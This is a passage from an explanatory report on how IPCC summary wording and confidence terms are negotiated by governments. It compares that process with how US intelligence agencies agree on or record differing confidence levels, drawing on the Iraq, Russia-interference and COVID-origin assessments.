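These limits apply to warming since 1861–1880 from carbon dioxide alone. The last row keeps the original limit, so the authors conceded nothing. Readers can also see how the limit changes with the risk they accept. A government that wants to emit more can now cite 1,560 billion tonnes, but the same sentence shows that the chance of success might be only about one in three. Several delegates said the new text was more neutral on policy.

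### The sixth assessment cycle

When governments approved the next physical science summary online in 2021, several wanted to strengthen the main finding. The draft said that "human influence has warmed the climate system", with no confidence term, because the authors considered it a fact. Luxembourg proposed adding that human influence had "unequivocally" caused the warming. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *54th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-54)* (2021) reported that France, Jamaica, the United Kingdom and others supported this, while Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it.

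The authors were willing to use the stronger word "unequivocally". During the talks, delegates narrowed the finding from "the climate system" to "the atmosphere, ocean, and land", the parts for which the human cause was unequivocal. Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India said that the level of confidence differed among the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the co-chair, answered that the wording was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed with her. Saudi Arabia eventually accepted the sentence with a small editorial change.

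The authors rejected some requests for stronger language. The draft said it was "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. Germany asked why this was not stated as fact. The authors explained that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference, and they kept the term. India wanted to call human influence the "sole" driver of sea level rise, where the draft had "very likely the main driver". The authors replied that several processes contribute to the rise, and the draft wording stayed.

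Some delegations questioned whether findings with low confidence belonged in the summary. Saudi Arabia raised this about a sentence on long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones. Masson-Delmotte replied that earlier summaries had also included such findings when they could matter for policy, and that governments had asked for clarity on which aspects of cyclones were changing. India and Saudi Arabia objected similarly to a projection that seas would eventually rise by about 19 to 22 metres with 5°C of warming. The authors said the information was particularly important to some countries. Delegates approved both passages after some clarification.

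The same argument had come up in Brussels, where the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and India wanted a table of impacts to include only high-confidence findings. An author replied that risk is probability times impact, so a less certain finding can matter more if the harm would be large. Leaving out every low-confidence finding would hide some of the worst possibilities from the countries most exposed to them, though it might look cautious. If such findings are included, however, readers may remember "22 metres" and forget the confidence grade.

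In March 2023, governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the IPCC's Synthesis Report. Much of its text came from summaries that governments had already approved. Ecuador questioned the "high confidence" attached to a sentence on the rapid rise in global surface temperature over the last 50 years, and India asked to delete the sentence. The IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, reminded them that the authors were responsible for deciding on qualifiers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023). Delegates changed "global warming" to "global surface temperature" and approved the sentence with "high confidence" unchanged.

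Lee's answer was clearer than anything the Bulletin records the chairs saying during the dispute over the Brussels header. It was also easier to give, because governments had already approved the wording and Ecuador and India would have had to explain what had changed since. Writers of a new report can't rely on earlier approval.

India did better with a narrower request. The draft expressed "very high confidence" that climate change would increase mental health problems. India asked whether the confidence level matched the rest of the report and said the finding applied only to the regions scientists had assessed. The authors confirmed the level but at first resisted adding this limit, which they said would make the sentence too complicated. They later suggested a footnote saying "in all assessed regions", and delegates agreed. Unlike the footnote in Paris, this one tells readers where the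 finding applies.

### How the disputes ended

| Outcome | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Term kept with a caveat | "Very likely" on human causation (Paris); "very high confidence" on mental health (Interlaken) |
| Term deleted | "Very high confidence" on natural systems, the likelihood statement on development goals and the confidence level on Himalayan glaciers (all Brussels) |
| Sentence deleted | The "likely" comparison with solar forcing (Paris) |
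| Wordings combined | "High confidence" and "emerging evidence" on hydrological systems (Brussels) |
| Term lowered | "Very high" to "high confidence" on marine and freshwater life (Brussels) |
| Term kept without a caveat | "Very unlikely" on ocean circulation (Paris); "unequivocal" on warming (Stockholm); "high confidence" on surface temperature (Interlaken) |
| Term replaced with numbers | "Likely" in the carbon limit (Stockholm) |
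| Term strengthened | "Unequivocally" on human influence (2021) |

Madrid is not in the table because the adjective disputed there was not on any scale. The cases in the table are among the clearest in five session reports, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. The table also leaves out changes that the authors made before a session to avoid an argument.

Still, only the term on marine and freshwater life was lowered a grade, and there is no record of the authors defending it. When the authors did defend a grade in plenary, governments either kept it or deleted it. They may have deleted grades rather than lowering them because deletion did not commit the authors to a judgement they did not hold, and it spared the objecting government the higher grade.

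Deletion is therefore an easy compromise for the people in the room, but it serves readers poorly. The published summaries from Paris and Interlaken include the footnotes, so readers can judge them, but the Brussels summary gives no sign that the header ever had a confidence level.

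## Does government approval weaken findings overall, or correct them?

To learn what approval usually does to confidence terms, someone would have to track every graded finding in several reports from the authors' draft to the approved summary and note whether its term strengthened, weakened or disappeared. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

It would also need to separate three effects. Governments may agree on a different confidence level from the one the authors chose, or on a sentence with no confidence level. Authors may also leave a finding out of the draft because they expect objections, and comparing the draft with the final text would not show that omission. Each effect can weaken a sound finding or keep a mistake out of the summary.

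### A count of 886 revisions

The most detailed evidence comes from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). The paper compares the drafts sent to governments for written comment with the approved texts for eight summaries, four from the 2007 reports and four from those of 2013–2014. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%.

A finding's length is a poor measure of its strength, because caveats also add words. In the 2013 summary on physical science, the findings on the slowdown in warming and other variability over decades grew from 54 words to 128, but we can't tell from the word count whether the longer version was more cautious.

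Deletions are more revealing. In six of the summaries, governments and authors together deleted between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they added. The rate was 33 for the 2014 summary on limiting climate change, which lost its figures on emissions by income group, and 47 for the one approved in Brussels. So Brussels, where many of the best-documented fights over confidence terms took place, was the most extreme of the eight. Mach and colleagues suggest that the tension there may have caused the deletions, or that heavy rewriting by the authors beforehand may have made the delegates' job harder and worsened the mood.

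For one summary, the 2014 one on the impacts of climate change, the team examined every revision. They also had the intermediate draft that the authors prepared after reading the written comments, so they could tell which changes came before the plenary. Of 886 revisions, 598 did and 288 came during it. Mach assigned each revision one or two purposes from a list of eleven and then checked her coding. Freeman queried the assignments, and they worked through each disagreement. The main purposes, as shares of all those assigned at each stage, were:

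| Purpose | Before the plenary | In the plenary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigor | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

Mach and colleagues combine emphasis and balance under the heading "nuances of expert judgment", which made up 17% of purposes in the plenary and 12% before it. Changes to confidence terms seem to fit better under "degree of qualification". That purpose applied to 34 revisions in the plenary (about 12% of revisions at that stage) and 55 before it (about 9%), so more of these adjustments happened before governments met than during the meeting.

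The article does not report whether the 34 plenary changes made statements weaker or stronger. All of them could have weakened statements, or half could have gone each way. The data file published with the article lists every revision, so another researcher could check, at least for this summary.

The team was not independent of the process it studied. Carnegie Science, where all four authors worked, noted at the time that Field had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary. He, Mach and Mastrandrea had also edited the full report. Their experience helped them identify why a sentence had changed, but they were classifying their own revisions. The summary also came from a fairly calm session, with 12 words deleted for every 100 added. The same analysis of the Brussels text might have produced different results.

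### Levels changed and levels removed

DeSmog, a website that tracks climate misinformation, made a rougher comparison for Brussels, setting selected passages from the draft next to the approved text. One row pairs a finding about Australia with one about Asia, but the comparison shows what happened to individual terms.

The most common change, made in at least 15 places, was to replace the draft's "likely", "very likely" or "virtually certain" with "projected". Coasts, for example, went from "very likely" to "projected" to face increasing risks. Like "could", "projected" has no probability range. However, the columns show only the wording of the sentences, so they would omit a confidence level given in a symbol or footnote.

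The changes do not look like an attempt to remove only the bad news, because good news was reworded too. The draft said that soybean yields in temperate parts of Latin America were "likely" to increase, and the final text said they were "projected" to. One term became stronger. The draft said that extreme precipitation was "likely" to increase in frequency and intensity, while the final text said that heavy precipitation was "very likely" to increase in frequency and left out intensity.

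In other passages, the likelihood term stayed the same but the claim changed. The draft said that roughly 20–30% of species were "likely" to be at "high risk of irreversible extinction" if warming exceeded 1.5–2.5°C. The approved version said they were "likely" to be at "increased risk of extinction", and it covered only species "assessed so far". Limiting the claim to assessed species was a fair correction, since the studies had not covered every species, but the new description of the risk weakened the finding. A researcher who counted only likelihood terms would miss both changes.

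It is also unclear how much of this the governments did. DeSmog labels its columns as before and after negotiations, but the draft in the "before" column seems to predate some of the authors' own revisions. That draft gave "high confidence" to the finding that human-caused warming had had a discernible influence on many physical and biological systems, and the approved text called this "likely". On the scales then in use, the change lowered the stated probability from about 80% to anything above 66%. But according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a lead author presented the finding to delegates as "likely", so the authors may have changed the wording before the debate. DeSmog also lists a deleted chart that closely resembles a box that, according to the co-chair, was removed in response to governments' comments.

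Other studies of wording address different questions. Dahl, for instance, analysed expressions of certainty in two approved IPCC summaries, from 2007 and 2013. This can show how the language changed between reports, but not how either text changed during approval.

### Objections that improved the text

The best example of a helpful objection concerns the Himalayan glaciers. The Brussels draft referred to their disappearance. India wanted the text to say they would "recede", and the United States pointed to an apparent inconsistency in the underlying report about glaciers disappearing by 2030. Delegates accepted "recede" and, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, removed the confidence level.

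The chapter wrongly said that the glaciers were "very likely" to disappear by 2035 (ConservationBytes blog post, *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency*, 2019), and the IPCC later had to retract this. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists the mistake among the events that led the IPCC to change its procedures.

On this point, the summary that governments negotiated was more accurate than the chapter that scientists had written and experts had reviewed. India may have objected for political reasons, but it was right to object. However, the same session accepted the chapters with a list of changes but without line-by-line approval, and the false date stayed in.

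China prompted a smaller correction by questioning a statement that "more than 90%" of 29,000 data series were consistent with warming. After the authors explained the data, delegates changed this to "more than 89%". Since 89 is not a round number, the true share was probably between 89% and 90%. If so, the draft was wrong, but by at most 290 series. Anyone with the data could check the figure, which made this easier to settle than the argument over "very high confidence" in the header above it.

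Several other objections in Brussels made the text more precise:

- China said that crop productivity would not fall everywhere if warming exceeded 3°C. After talking to the authors, delegates limited the decrease to "some regions".
- Delegates could not agree whether "some" or "many" types of hydrological systems were affected. The authors explained that it was four out of at least ten, and Saudi Arabia suggested simply listing them.
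- China got the confidence level on marine and freshwater life lowered to match most of the examples.

A valid objection could still remove useful information from the summary. Algeria, China, Ghana, Mali and others questioned a map that showed a large increase in water runoff in the Sahara. The increase was a percentage of very little water, and the authors said that the models disagreed about the region, which they could have masked. They presented a new map in millimetres per day, but delegates did not agree on that one either. The approved summary has no runoff map, so readers lost the projections for the rest of the world because of a problem with the Sahara.

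### Findings that never reach the draft

The authors can avoid such arguments by leaving a finding out. Jessica O'Reilly, in *Uncertainty*, writes that authors decide in advance which statements to defend in the plenary and leave others in the chapters or the Technical Summary, where governments look less closely. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a lead author of a health chapter, suggests that critical comments during drafting may also lead authors to avoid clear statements.

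It is hard to know how often this happens, because authors have to leave out most of what is in the chapters anyway, and only they know which omissions were due to fear of an objection. In the IPCC's special reports of 2018 and 2019, low-confidence findings are fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the summaries for policymakers. But they are already rare in the chapters' executive summaries, which governments do not approve line by line. This must be partly because authors prefer to put their firmest findings first. One author said in an interview cited by O'Reilly that having to consider the confidence level before promoting a statement to the summary was a "reality check".

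This selection also makes it misleading to compare the summary's average confidence with the chapter's. Suppose a chapter has ten findings with high confidence and ten with low confidence, and the authors include only the first ten in the summary. If governments then lower two of them to medium, the summary will still have a higher average confidence than the chapter. A researcher would have to follow each finding separately to notice the two downgrades.

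Expecting objections from governments can also lead scientists to support their findings better. Before the 2013 session, the scientists writing a chapter on long-term climate change had heard that some governments disliked its focus on cumulative emissions. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget entered climate policy, they kept the finding and strengthened the support for each sentence. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the finding in the plenary, but it survived. O'Reilly suggests that such pressure may be one reason IPCC reports now use more confidence terms, since authors know that governments will ask how certain they are.

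### Caution that does not come from governments

Some researchers think IPCC reports understate what scientists know. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted the confidence levels and likelihood terms in the 2013 report on physical science and describe the results on ConservationBytes. The average confidence level was "medium", most likelihood terms came from the middle of the scale, and the categories of greatest certainty never reached 8% of the total.

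Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern in the 13 chapters they examined as in the summaries. Governments do not approve the chapters line by line, so approval can't be the main cause. The researchers blame the design of the scales, the complexity of the climate and the fear of being caught in an error. Authors who exaggerate a risk can expect attacks from lobbyists, while those who understate it will mostly face criticism from a few other scientists. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* makes a similar argument about scientists' reputations, but adds government lobbying as a cause.

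The count does not prove that the terms were too weak. A report that covers clouds, aerosols and regional rainfall will contain many findings that deserve only medium confidence, no matter how certain scientists are that humans are warming the planet. ConservationBytes cites later research that found faster warming and higher sea levels than the IPCC had estimated. That is better evidence of caution, but it rests on two selected examples. The Himalayan date was an error in the opposite direction.

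One could test the terms by checking how often findings turned out to be right, but the IPCC's nested ranges would make this awkward because "likely" includes everything that counts as "very likely". If 95% of the "likely" findings proved correct, "likely" would have been accurate, although many of those findings could have been called "very likely".

A high threshold for reporting findings can also keep them from readers, even when no government objects. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues that the IPCC should routinely use "more likely than not", which matches a standard courts apply. The IPCC's 2010 guidance mentions the term only in a footnote. Authors who wait for "likely" may leave out a conclusion that has a 60% chance of being true.

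### Was any of it political?

People who have run the process tend to defend it. John Houghton, an IPCC leader, wrote in 2007 that nobody had added or changed wording in the summaries "for political or ideological reasons", as De Pryck reports. When the 2013 summary on physical science came out, co-chair Thomas Stocker described the edits mostly as attempts to express the science more clearly. "The essence of this was not changed," he said, according to Scientific American's *Spot the Differences in New IPCC Report*. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called approval "a little jewel" because it lets scientists test their explanations on governments.

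Social scientists who have studied the sessions describe them as more like a negotiation, with much arguing and compromise and some bargaining. De Pryck cites research that found negotiation could produce "least-common denominator generalities", and notes the suggestion that governments add caveats until a statement is too generic to be useful. But she thinks most government comments make the summaries clearer, including some that are politically motivated.

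Houghton's claim is too strong because it covers every change, and Brussels seems to provide a counterexample. The draft said that assessing key vulnerabilities could help governments identify "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate, a phrase from the UN climate treaty. The United States and Saudi Arabia objected. A lead author replied that the working group's mandate specifically included this part of the treaty, but the reference was deleted anyway. The deletion does not seem to have corrected a scientific error.

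Stocker's claim is more modest and fits the evidence better. The central findings on warming and its causes have kept their terms through several approvals, even when governments with strong interests opposed them. Other findings can still lose substantial content, as when governments cut the emissions figures in 2014.

More serious allegations followed the 2023 Interlaken session. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* summarised news reports that delegates from countries producing fossil fuels and meat had obtained changes that directly contradicted the scientific evidence. If this is true, the IPCC authors failed in their role of preventing such changes.

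More systematic evidence on political motives is starting to appear. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, study governments' written comments on a draft summary and argue that governments' attempts to influence the text depend on their national interests. But a government with an interest in the wording may also read the draft most carefully, so each request still has to be checked against the evidence.

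## How do intelligence agencies agree on a confidence level?

US intelligence agencies also go through some of their reports line by line and argue about confidence levels. But an agency that disagrees with a judgement in a National Intelligence Estimate, or with the confidence attached to it, can have its own view printed in the estimate, an option IPCC delegations rarely use. The agencies therefore don't have to settle on one level, and no agency can get a level deleted just by holding out.

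### From draft to approval

An estimate usually begins with a request from a senior official, a military leader or the chair of a congressional committee. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who report to the Director of National Intelligence, circulates an outline of the questions and a schedule. One of its officers chooses someone to write the draft, and the Council usually reviews the draft before the agencies see it. Agency experts prepare comments, agency representatives meet to discuss the text, and the CIA's clandestine service checks the sources. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, the last step is approval by the National Intelligence Board, which is made up of senior agency representatives and chaired by the Director.

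The representatives' meeting is the nearest equivalent to an IPCC plenary. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains that the representatives go through the full text line by line and, in consultation with their agencies, assign a confidence level to each key judgement. IPCC delegations challenge levels that the authors have already chosen, whereas the representatives both challenge the levels and help to set them, and they have their own analysts who have worked on the subject. But nobody at the meeting has quite the role of the IPCC's authors, who can reject a change because it does not fit a longer public report.

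The meetings can take days. For one 2007 estimate, the Council held its first discussions in October 2006 and sent out a draft in May, and the Board approved it on 21 June. According to the estimate's own note on the process, reproduced by OODA Loop, analysts were encouraged to register dissents, and the text included the reactions of two outside experts.

Unlike an IPCC summary, an intelligence estimate is the responsibility of one official. Its conclusions count as the official position of the Director of National Intelligence, but its text or footnotes may also include alternative views, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The Director can therefore approve a judgement that some agencies reject, and those agencies don't have to endorse it.

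This arrangement goes back to the 1950s, when a Board of National Estimates at the CIA managed the drafting for the director. Sometimes several agencies' representatives jointly opposed the Board's draft and asked for their view to become the main text, with the Board's in a footnote. The Board refused because the estimate belonged to the director and did not depend on a majority. Board members thought that without recorded dissents, they would have had to negotiate compromises until the estimates were meaningless.

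Agencies still have reasons to compromise. In the 1950s, their representatives saw a footnote as the worst place for their view to end up, much as governments do in the IPCC. The Belfer Center lists "lowest common denominator" language, gridlock and groupthink among the risks of the modern process.

Agencies can also have an interest in the answer. In the late 1950s, the Air Force wanted many more bombers, and it dissented from estimates that the Soviet Union would expand its heavy bomber force only modestly. During the Vietnam War, the Navy objected to any suggestion that North Vietnam was getting supplies past the Navy's coastal blockade. The officers may well have believed what they wrote. But each dissent named the service behind it, so readers could take that service's interests into account. Readers can't do this when an IPCC contact group changes a word in a closed meeting.

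Unlike IPCC delegations, the agencies also all serve the same president. Fourteen other countries resisted when China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken "very likely" in Paris in 2007. If a president wants a particular answer, every agency head may feel pressure to give it. But an estimate is usually about a foreign country, which takes no part in the negotiation and can't ask for a weaker term.

Secrecy also makes intelligence estimates harder to check. A reader who doubts a confidence level in an IPCC chapter can look up the studies behind it. The evidence for an intelligence estimate usually stays classified, and sometimes even the reviewers have not seen all of it.

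### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, an intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty experts had worked on the draft, the Board of National Estimates had reviewed it, and a committee of agency heads had approved it.

A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board, what odds he and his colleagues had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members the same question, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest spread in between.

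Suppose the State Department had been considering a plan that made sense only if the chance of an attack was above 50%. Kent's odds would have supported the plan and his most sceptical colleague's would have ruled it out, yet the two analysts had approved the same sentence. Readers also could not tell whether the danger was growing. A follow-up estimate found no new evidence on Soviet intentions, but it reported that military preparations in the region were continuing and gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. It then repeated the phrase "serious possibility".

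The Board's members thought they agreed, whereas IPCC delegates in Brussels knew that they disagreed and sometimes used a vague word such as "could" to end the argument. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in its series, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on words while meaning different things by them.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this:

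| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds the analysts could not estimate. They also ruled out adding an adjective, as in "serious possibility".

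Some colleagues liked the table, some laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued that it gave language a false precision. The poets were right that readers might ignore the definitions, however carefully writers followed them. Rank was another obstacle. Kent asked who would tell the director of the CIA, who chaired the final meeting, that the change he had just written broke the rules. Kent gave up on an official vocabulary and settled for nagging people.

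The agencies' current probability scale would have exposed the disagreement in 1951. The Board members' odds ranged from 20% to 80%, which covers "unlikely", "roughly even chance" and "likely", so no single term would have suited all of them. They would have had to discuss the evidence again or record a split. A scale with numbers can make a text harder to agree on, but only because it reveals existing differences. Confidence levels do less to reveal such differences, because the agencies have no shared definitions of them.

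### Iraq, 2002

In September 2002, President George W. Bush asked Congress for authority to use force against Iraq, largely because of its suspected weapons of mass destruction. There was no current intelligence estimate on those weapons, and Senator Dianne Feinstein asked for one "on an immediate basis" because she thought Congress needed it before voting. Estimates normally took months, but the agencies finished this one in less than three weeks, partly by drawing on papers they had already written.

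The agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that it was continuing its weapons programmes, including the nuclear one, and expanding them in some areas. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one between 2007 and 2009. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

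Some agencies had dissented on parts of this:

- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research saw too little evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. It also doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.
- The Department of Energy also thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, but it agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.
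- The Air Force's intelligence director disagreed that Iraq's new drones were "probably" meant to deliver biological weapons.

The dissents were better than the majority view on each of these points, so a reader who counted the agencies on each side would have reached the wrong conclusion. The Department of Energy's dissent was particularly important, because the department runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and knew more about centrifuges than most of the agencies that outvoted it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a presidential commission later worried that vague language in estimates could hide cases in which the dissenting agency had more expertise.

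Printing a dissent also helps only those who can read it. The government released a public paper on Iraq's weapons in the same month as the classified estimate. The paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed with the majority about the tubes, but it did not identify their agencies. It left out the State Department's broader dissent on the nuclear programme.

The right to dissent made little difference on chemical and biological weapons, because hardly anyone disagreed with the main finding. Later inquiries attributed this mainly to poor analysis. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the major key judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. It also concluded that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties to policymakers, according to excerpts in OnTheIssues' *the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq*.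 Analysts had assumed that Iraq had the weapons and read ambiguous evidence as confirmation.

The committee also described a "layering" problem, in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose analysts think there is an 80% chance that a factory makes chemical weapons, and an 80% chance that, if it does, the army has a stockpile. The chance that both are true is only 64% (0.8 × 0.8), but an analyst who treats the first judgement as a fact will report an 80% chance of a stockpile.

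The presidential WMD Commission reported in 2005 that it had found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. It concluded that they had told the president what they believed and were "simply wrong". The commission had no mandate to examine how political leaders used the intelligence, so its finding does not clear them. But the finding does suggest that the agencies' "high confidence" in their judgments about Iraq's weapons did not come from bargaining with each other. Almost all the reporting on mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. A negotiator who insisted on a weaker term, for whatever reason, would have improved the estimate.

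The agencies later changed the process. The clandestine service now has to review the sources, and the Director's office promised to highlight differences between agencies and explain the reasons for them. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme put the differing views in the main text instead of in footnotes.

### Russian interference, 2016–2017

The agencies disagreed more openly about a confidence level after the 2016 US presidential election. On 6 December 2016, President Barack Obama asked for an assessment of Russian interference, to be completed before he left office in January. The CIA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, prepared it together. It was an Intelligence Community Assessment rather than an NIE, but it went through a similar review.

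The CIA wrote the draft in less than a week. On 19 December, agency representatives held their only in-person meeting to review it line by line. Most of them first saw the draft and the sensitive reporting behind it at that meeting or just before it. This account comes from the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025).

The draft said in a single finding that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, wanted to undermine faith in US democracy, damage Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump win. Everyone at the meeting was comfortable with "high confidence" for the first two goals, which had several good sources. The NSA and a few other participants did not want to apply it to the third, citing the small number of sources, the lack of corroboration and the possibility of another explanation.

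The drafters responded by separating the third goal from the others, and NSA eventually settled on "moderate confidence". The public version, in ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), records that all three agencies agreed that Putin "aspired to help" Trump's chances when possible. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and NSA had moderate confidence.

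All three agencies had high confidence that Putin had ordered the influence campaign and had developed a clear preference for Trump. Their only disagreement was that NSA was less sure he had tried to act on that preference.

Still, the line-by-line review worked well on this point. NSA's objection showed that a strong confidence level suited to two well-supported claims had also been applied to a weaker one. IPCC authors might have had to choose between lowering the level for everyone and deleting it. Here the CIA and FBI kept the level they believed in, and NSA kept its own.

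The Senate Intelligence Committee and the CIA have since reviewed the result. The committee, under a Republican chairman and a Democratic vice chairman, interviewed the people who wrote and supervised the assessment. Its *Committee Findings on the 2017 Intelligence Community Assessment* (2018) concluded that the split reflected real analytic differences, and the fourth volume of its *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* gave a longer account in 2020. The CIA's review came in 2025, at the request of its new director, John Ratcliffe.

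| | Senate Intelligence Committee | CIA review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two confidence levels | Both were justified, and the agencies debated them openly | "High" was not justified, and "moderate" fitted the standards better |
| The short deadline | It contributed to the lack of a formal test of competing explanations, but there were no significant problems with the analysis | It left too little time for debate, and the authors did not explore other explanations |
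| Pressure on analysts | None of the analysts reported any | The drafters reported none, but the agency heads' involvement risked discouraging debate |
| Overall | A sound assessment | A defensible assessment, with much strong analysis and serious problems in one judgement |

The two reviews agree on more than the political argument about them suggests. In both, the assessment's drafters said nobody had pressed them to reach a particular conclusion. The CIA's reviewers counted 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources behind the assessment and praised its clear statements of confidence. They also warned against taking the problems with one judgement as a sign of wider failings.

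They mainly disagree about what counts as support. According to the assessment's annex on terms, high confidence "generally" means high-quality information from multiple sources. The CIA's reviewers found that the authors had emphasised a single classified report to support the claim that Putin aspired to help Trump. The reviewers accepted that the report was credible and that the authors had read it in the most natural way, although one CIA officer complained that five people had read a key clause in five ways. The Senate committee counted more kinds of evidence, including public comments by Russian leaders and Russian state media coverage.

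Whether those extra sources justify "high" depends on whether they would have looked different if the claim were false. Most analysts reasoned that in a two-person race, hurting Clinton meant helping Trump. But Moscow expected Clinton to win for much of the campaign, so Putin might have attacked her to weaken her as president. The attacks would have looked much the same either way, so they do little to show which motive he had. Praise for Trump in Russian media is better evidence that Putin wanted to help him. The CIA's reviewers also found credible reports, missing from the assessment, suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about the outcome. "Moderate" therefore seems easier to defend, at least under the agencies' own published definition.

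Outsiders cannot easily learn more about the confidence debate because the government blacked out most of the Senate committee's section on it. The public version of the assessment, released in January 2017, showed that NSA was less certain but did not explain why, so readers could not tell that the agency was worried about the number of sources.

### What the agencies did bargain over

Because they could print two confidence levels, the agencies had much less need to bargain over confidence, but they still bargained over what else went into the assessment. The FBI wanted to include the "Steele dossier", a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia compiled by a former British intelligence officer. FBI officials argued that Obama had asked for everything the agencies knew. CIA analysts thought the material did not meet basic standards, and one of them said they had "a bitter argument"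 with the FBI about it.

According to the CIA's review, FBI leaders made clear that their participation depended on the dossier's inclusion. The agencies' leaders compromised by putting a two-page summary in an annex to the most highly classified version of the assessment, with a warning that the analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions. The Senate committee accepted that the dossier had played no part in the judgements. The CIA's reviewers objected that the main text still listed the annex among the support for the claim that Putin aspired to help Trump. If the reviewers are right, the compromise made a weakly supported judgement look stronger without changing its confidence level.

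The choice of participants also mattered. John Brennan, then director of the CIA, had arranged for only the CIA, FBI, NSA and ODNI to coordinate the text. This left out the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had written the most important dissent on Iraq. Nobody can know whether either would have disagreed this time. But an agency can't use its right to dissent if it is excluded from the process, so leaving out a likely objector can protect a confidence level more effectively than arguing with it.

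Senior officials were also unusually involved. One working day before the 19 December meeting, Brennan wrote to CIA staff that he, the FBI director and the Director of National Intelligence had a "strong consensus" on the scope, nature and intent of the interference. On 30 December, the two heads of the CIA centre responsible for Russia advised him to remove the "aspired" judgement because it was weakly supported and unnecessary, but it stayed in. Mike Rogers, the head of NSA, had warned Brennan that his analysts were not fully comfortable with the time they had been given.

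The 2025 review has its own critics. Stars and Stripes (2025) called it Ratcliffe's latest effort to challenge how the agencies had handled the Russia investigation, and noted that he had vocally supported Trump in Congress. The CIA (2025) anticipated such doubts by stressing that career professionals with decades of experience had carried out the review. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accused Ratcliffe of encouraging people to rewrite history based on a review that focused on one sentence.

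Later that month, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, went much further and accused Obama and other former officials of a treasonous conspiracy. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) called the accusation baseless. The CIA's review does not support it either, since the reviewers considered the assessment defensible as a whole.

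### The origins of COVID-19

The agencies used separate confidence levels even more when they assessed the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021, they agreed that natural infection from an animal and a laboratory-related accident were both plausible, but they disagreed on which was more likely. According to CBS News, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, and one agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. Others could not decide.

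Three agencies have since come out publicly for a laboratory origin:

| | 2021 | 2023 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory, moderate confidence | No change announced |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence | No change announced |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural, low confidence | Natural, no level published | No change announced |

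The Department of Energy reportedly changed its assessment because of new intelligence, but Al Jazeera's *CIA says 'more likely' COVID-19 originated from a lab* cited reports that the CIA had reassessed existing information. The CIA began that work under President Joe Biden and finished it before Ratcliffe took over the agency, but published the result after he arrived. Ratcliffe had said in 2023 that the laboratory theory was the only one supported by "science, intelligence, and common sense", according to Fortune (2025). The CIA's statement was much more cautious and described both explanations as still plausible.

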